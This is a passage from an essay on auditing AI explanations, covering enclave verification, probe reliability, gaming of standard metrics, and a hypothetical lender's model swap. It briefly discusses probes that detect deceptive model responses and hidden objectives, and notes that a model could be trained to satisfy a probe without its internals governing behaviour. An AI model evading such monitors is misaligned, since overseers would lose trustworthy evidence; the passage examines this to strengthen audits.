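An independent verifier reproduces these results inside a secure enclave, hardware that runs the model without revealing its weights. The company cannot lower the minimum scores. The probe, for example, must rank a relevant example above an irrelevant one at least 95 per cent of the time. The verifier publishes the outcome even if reproduction fails. Seth and Sankarapu think enclaves can already handle probes and smaller experiments on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not full experiments on models with more than 405 billion.

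Critics can object that internal evidence is too unreliable for this role, because a probe can give reproducible results that are unrelated to how the model makes its decision. Seth and Sankarapu answer that agreement among three methods is harder to fake or reach by accident, and that governments should narrow their claims if the pilot fails.

The three methods could still all be wrong in the same way. If every prompt about weapons in the test data named a pathogen, the probe might detect the names, the identified components might process them, and safety training might have strengthened both. The argument began with hidden objectives, but the pilot would not show that a model has none, because it covers only claims that a verifier can settle with test cases.

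When the property a probe detects is rare, even an accurate probe can produce more false alarms than correct ones. Seth and Sankarapu cite probes that caught at least 95 per cent of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of honest ones. If one response in 1,000 were deceptive, 100,000 responses would produce about 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones. Such a probe could help investigators choose what to examine, but an alarm alone would be weak evidence of deception.

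Barez and colleagues recommend combining internal evidence with behavioural and adversarial tests, so a regulator has good reason to request both. A confirmed internal fault should count against a company's claim, but finding no fault should support the claim only for the part of the model that the analysts examined.

### Standard metrics and the incentive to optimise

In *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) call for standard metrics for properties such as faithfulness and robustness, plus additional metrics for fields such as medicine and finance. They argue that without standard metrics, companies can change a test's settings until their explanations do well.

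Suppose a poor explanation has a 10 per cent chance of passing under each of 20 defensible settings. If the results were independent, it would have an 88 per cent chance of passing under at least one (1 − 0.9²⁰). Real settings give overlapping results, so the chance would be lower, but a company that reported only its best result would still gain an unfair advantage. Prescribing one setting would remove that advantage.

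If the test is fixed, however, a company can design its explanations to pass. For example, if the test always deletes the five highest-scoring words, a developer could choose the five whose removal damages the text most, regardless of their role in ordinary decisions. The 2025 paper recommends adversarial testing and regular validation to prevent this. In their 2026 paper, Seth and Sankarapu concede that a company could also train its model to produce internal patterns that satisfy a probe but do not control the model's behaviour in use.

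Others object that no single set of metrics suits every field, or that metrics miss problems an expert would notice. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, favour minimal guidelines that researchers can revise, and warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. They describe two studies that gave conflicting explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study found that both were partly right, but that differences in method had made them impossible to compare. The first two studies had passed peer review and might also have passed a checklist.

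A regulator could reduce the incentive to optimise explanations for the test by publishing the required properties and minimum scores, while keeping the test cases secret and replacing them regularly. The auditor could choose test settings at random from a published list of defensible ones. Results would be slightly harder to compare from year to year, but a company would have to improve its explanations across all the listed settings.

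### Illustration: a lender replaces its model

In this hypothetical example, a lender uses a transformer that reads two years of account entries and estimates an applicant's probability of default. It refuses anyone above 8 per cent. Its technical file contains relevance maps over the entries, and its refusal letters give counterfactuals. To save computation, the lender then switches to a hybrid model in which most layers are state-space layers and a few use attention.

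The new model makes the same decision for 970 of 1,000 test applicants, and the lender wants to keep its existing explanations for those 970. The auditor should reject this, because the same decision can have a different cause in the new model. For one refused applicant, both models estimate a 12 per cent probability of default.

| Change to the record | Transformer's new estimate | Hybrid's new estimate |
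|---|---|---|
| Remove one missed payment | 7% | 11% |
| Remove three large cash withdrawals | 11% | 7% |

The old letter correctly stated that the applicant would have got the loan if they had not missed the payment, but that statement is false for the new model.

*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) lists model changes among the events that should trigger a new assessment. It compiles 43 requirements from earlier research and reports a survey of 128 practitioners, who strongly supported 41 of them. The survey measured opinions about auditing AI systems in general, and nobody has yet tested the requirements in real audits. For the lender's explanations, reassessment after model changes would mean the following.

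| Evidence in the old file | Can it stand? | What the lender must do |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of whether applicants understand the letter's wording | Yes, if the format stays the same | Keep the results |
| Counterfactuals | No | Run the hybrid on each altered record |
| Relevance maps | No | Use rules suited to both kinds of layer, then compare the scores with measured effects |
| SHAP values | No | Recalculate them, with the old baseline if it is still appropriate |
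| Stability results | No | Repeat them with new seeds, settings and small changes to records |
| Features and circuits | Only as hypotheses | Search again and test the causal claims |
| Tests of whether staff can predict the model's decisions | No | Repeat them with the new explanations |

If the lender files a circuit, it should also show that most defensible analyses lead to the same statement, as *Explanation Multiplicity* proposes.

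The state-space layers need an additional test because their fixed-size state may gradually lose information about an early entry. The auditor could move a missed payment from the second month to the twenty-second and check whether the explanation changes in line with the score. Deleting entries is also important here because a MambaLRP map cannot directly credit an entry for making the model discard others.

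*Toward Structured Financial Foundation Models* (2026) proposes that explanations should change when something material changes and stay stable otherwise. The auditor should decide what is material by how the model responds to the change. For example, a payment's reference number ought to be irrelevant, but if changing it changes the score, a faithful explanation has to include it.

#### What a version-bound explanation would record

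*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) recommends updating the argument for a system's safety with each round of design or testing and keeping every version. The lender could do the same for explanations.

| Item | Entry for the hybrid |
|---|---|
| Model | A digital fingerprint of the weights, plus the versions of the tokeniser and data-preparation software |
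| Decision rule | Refuse above 8 per cent |
| Explanation method | Software version, settings, baseline and seeds |
| Results | Scores on all five dimensions, with failures |
| Coverage | Personal loans only, tested on 1,000 applicants |
| Status of claims | Which are automated hypotheses and which have passed a human or causal check |
| Access | The auditor could inspect activations but not the training data |
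| Expiry | Any change to the weights, data preparation or decision rule |

The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters a weight. The decision rule belongs in the record because a new threshold can make a counterfactual false even if the model stays the same. If the refusal threshold fell to 6 per cent, removing the three withdrawals would no longer get the loan approved.

Lee and colleagues point out that a buyer may be unable to stop an outside supplier from updating a model after the buyer has assessed it. If the lender buys its hybrid, the contract should require the supplier to keep the version fixed or give notice before updating it. The lender could also run the model on the same 1,000 applicants every week. A change in their scores would reveal an update, but an update could also leave those scores unchanged.

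#### Who needs access to the internals

Reasons, a counterfactual and the data behind them are more useful to the applicant than the model's weights, which the applicant doesn't need. An authority can check all three on the applicant's behalf. An auditor can test counterfactuals and SHAP values by running the model on altered records, as long as the auditor chooses the records.

To check relevance maps, features or circuits, the auditor also needs to read gradients and activations and to change activations during a run. The lender or its supplier could allow this in a secure enclave. The regulator would normally need only the record and the power to have the tests repeated independently.

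Full access for every refusal would be excessive. *Toward Structured Financial Foundation Models* warns that more detailed records can expose restricted information, require more computation and overwhelm readers. The lender could give each applicant a checked counterfactual and run the internal tests only on a sample of cases that the auditor chooses.

If the supplier refuses access to the internals, the record should state how that limits the conclusions, as Owotogbe and colleagues recommend. The lender could still show that removing the withdrawals would change the decision, but it could not present a circuit as evidence of how the hybrid reached that decision.
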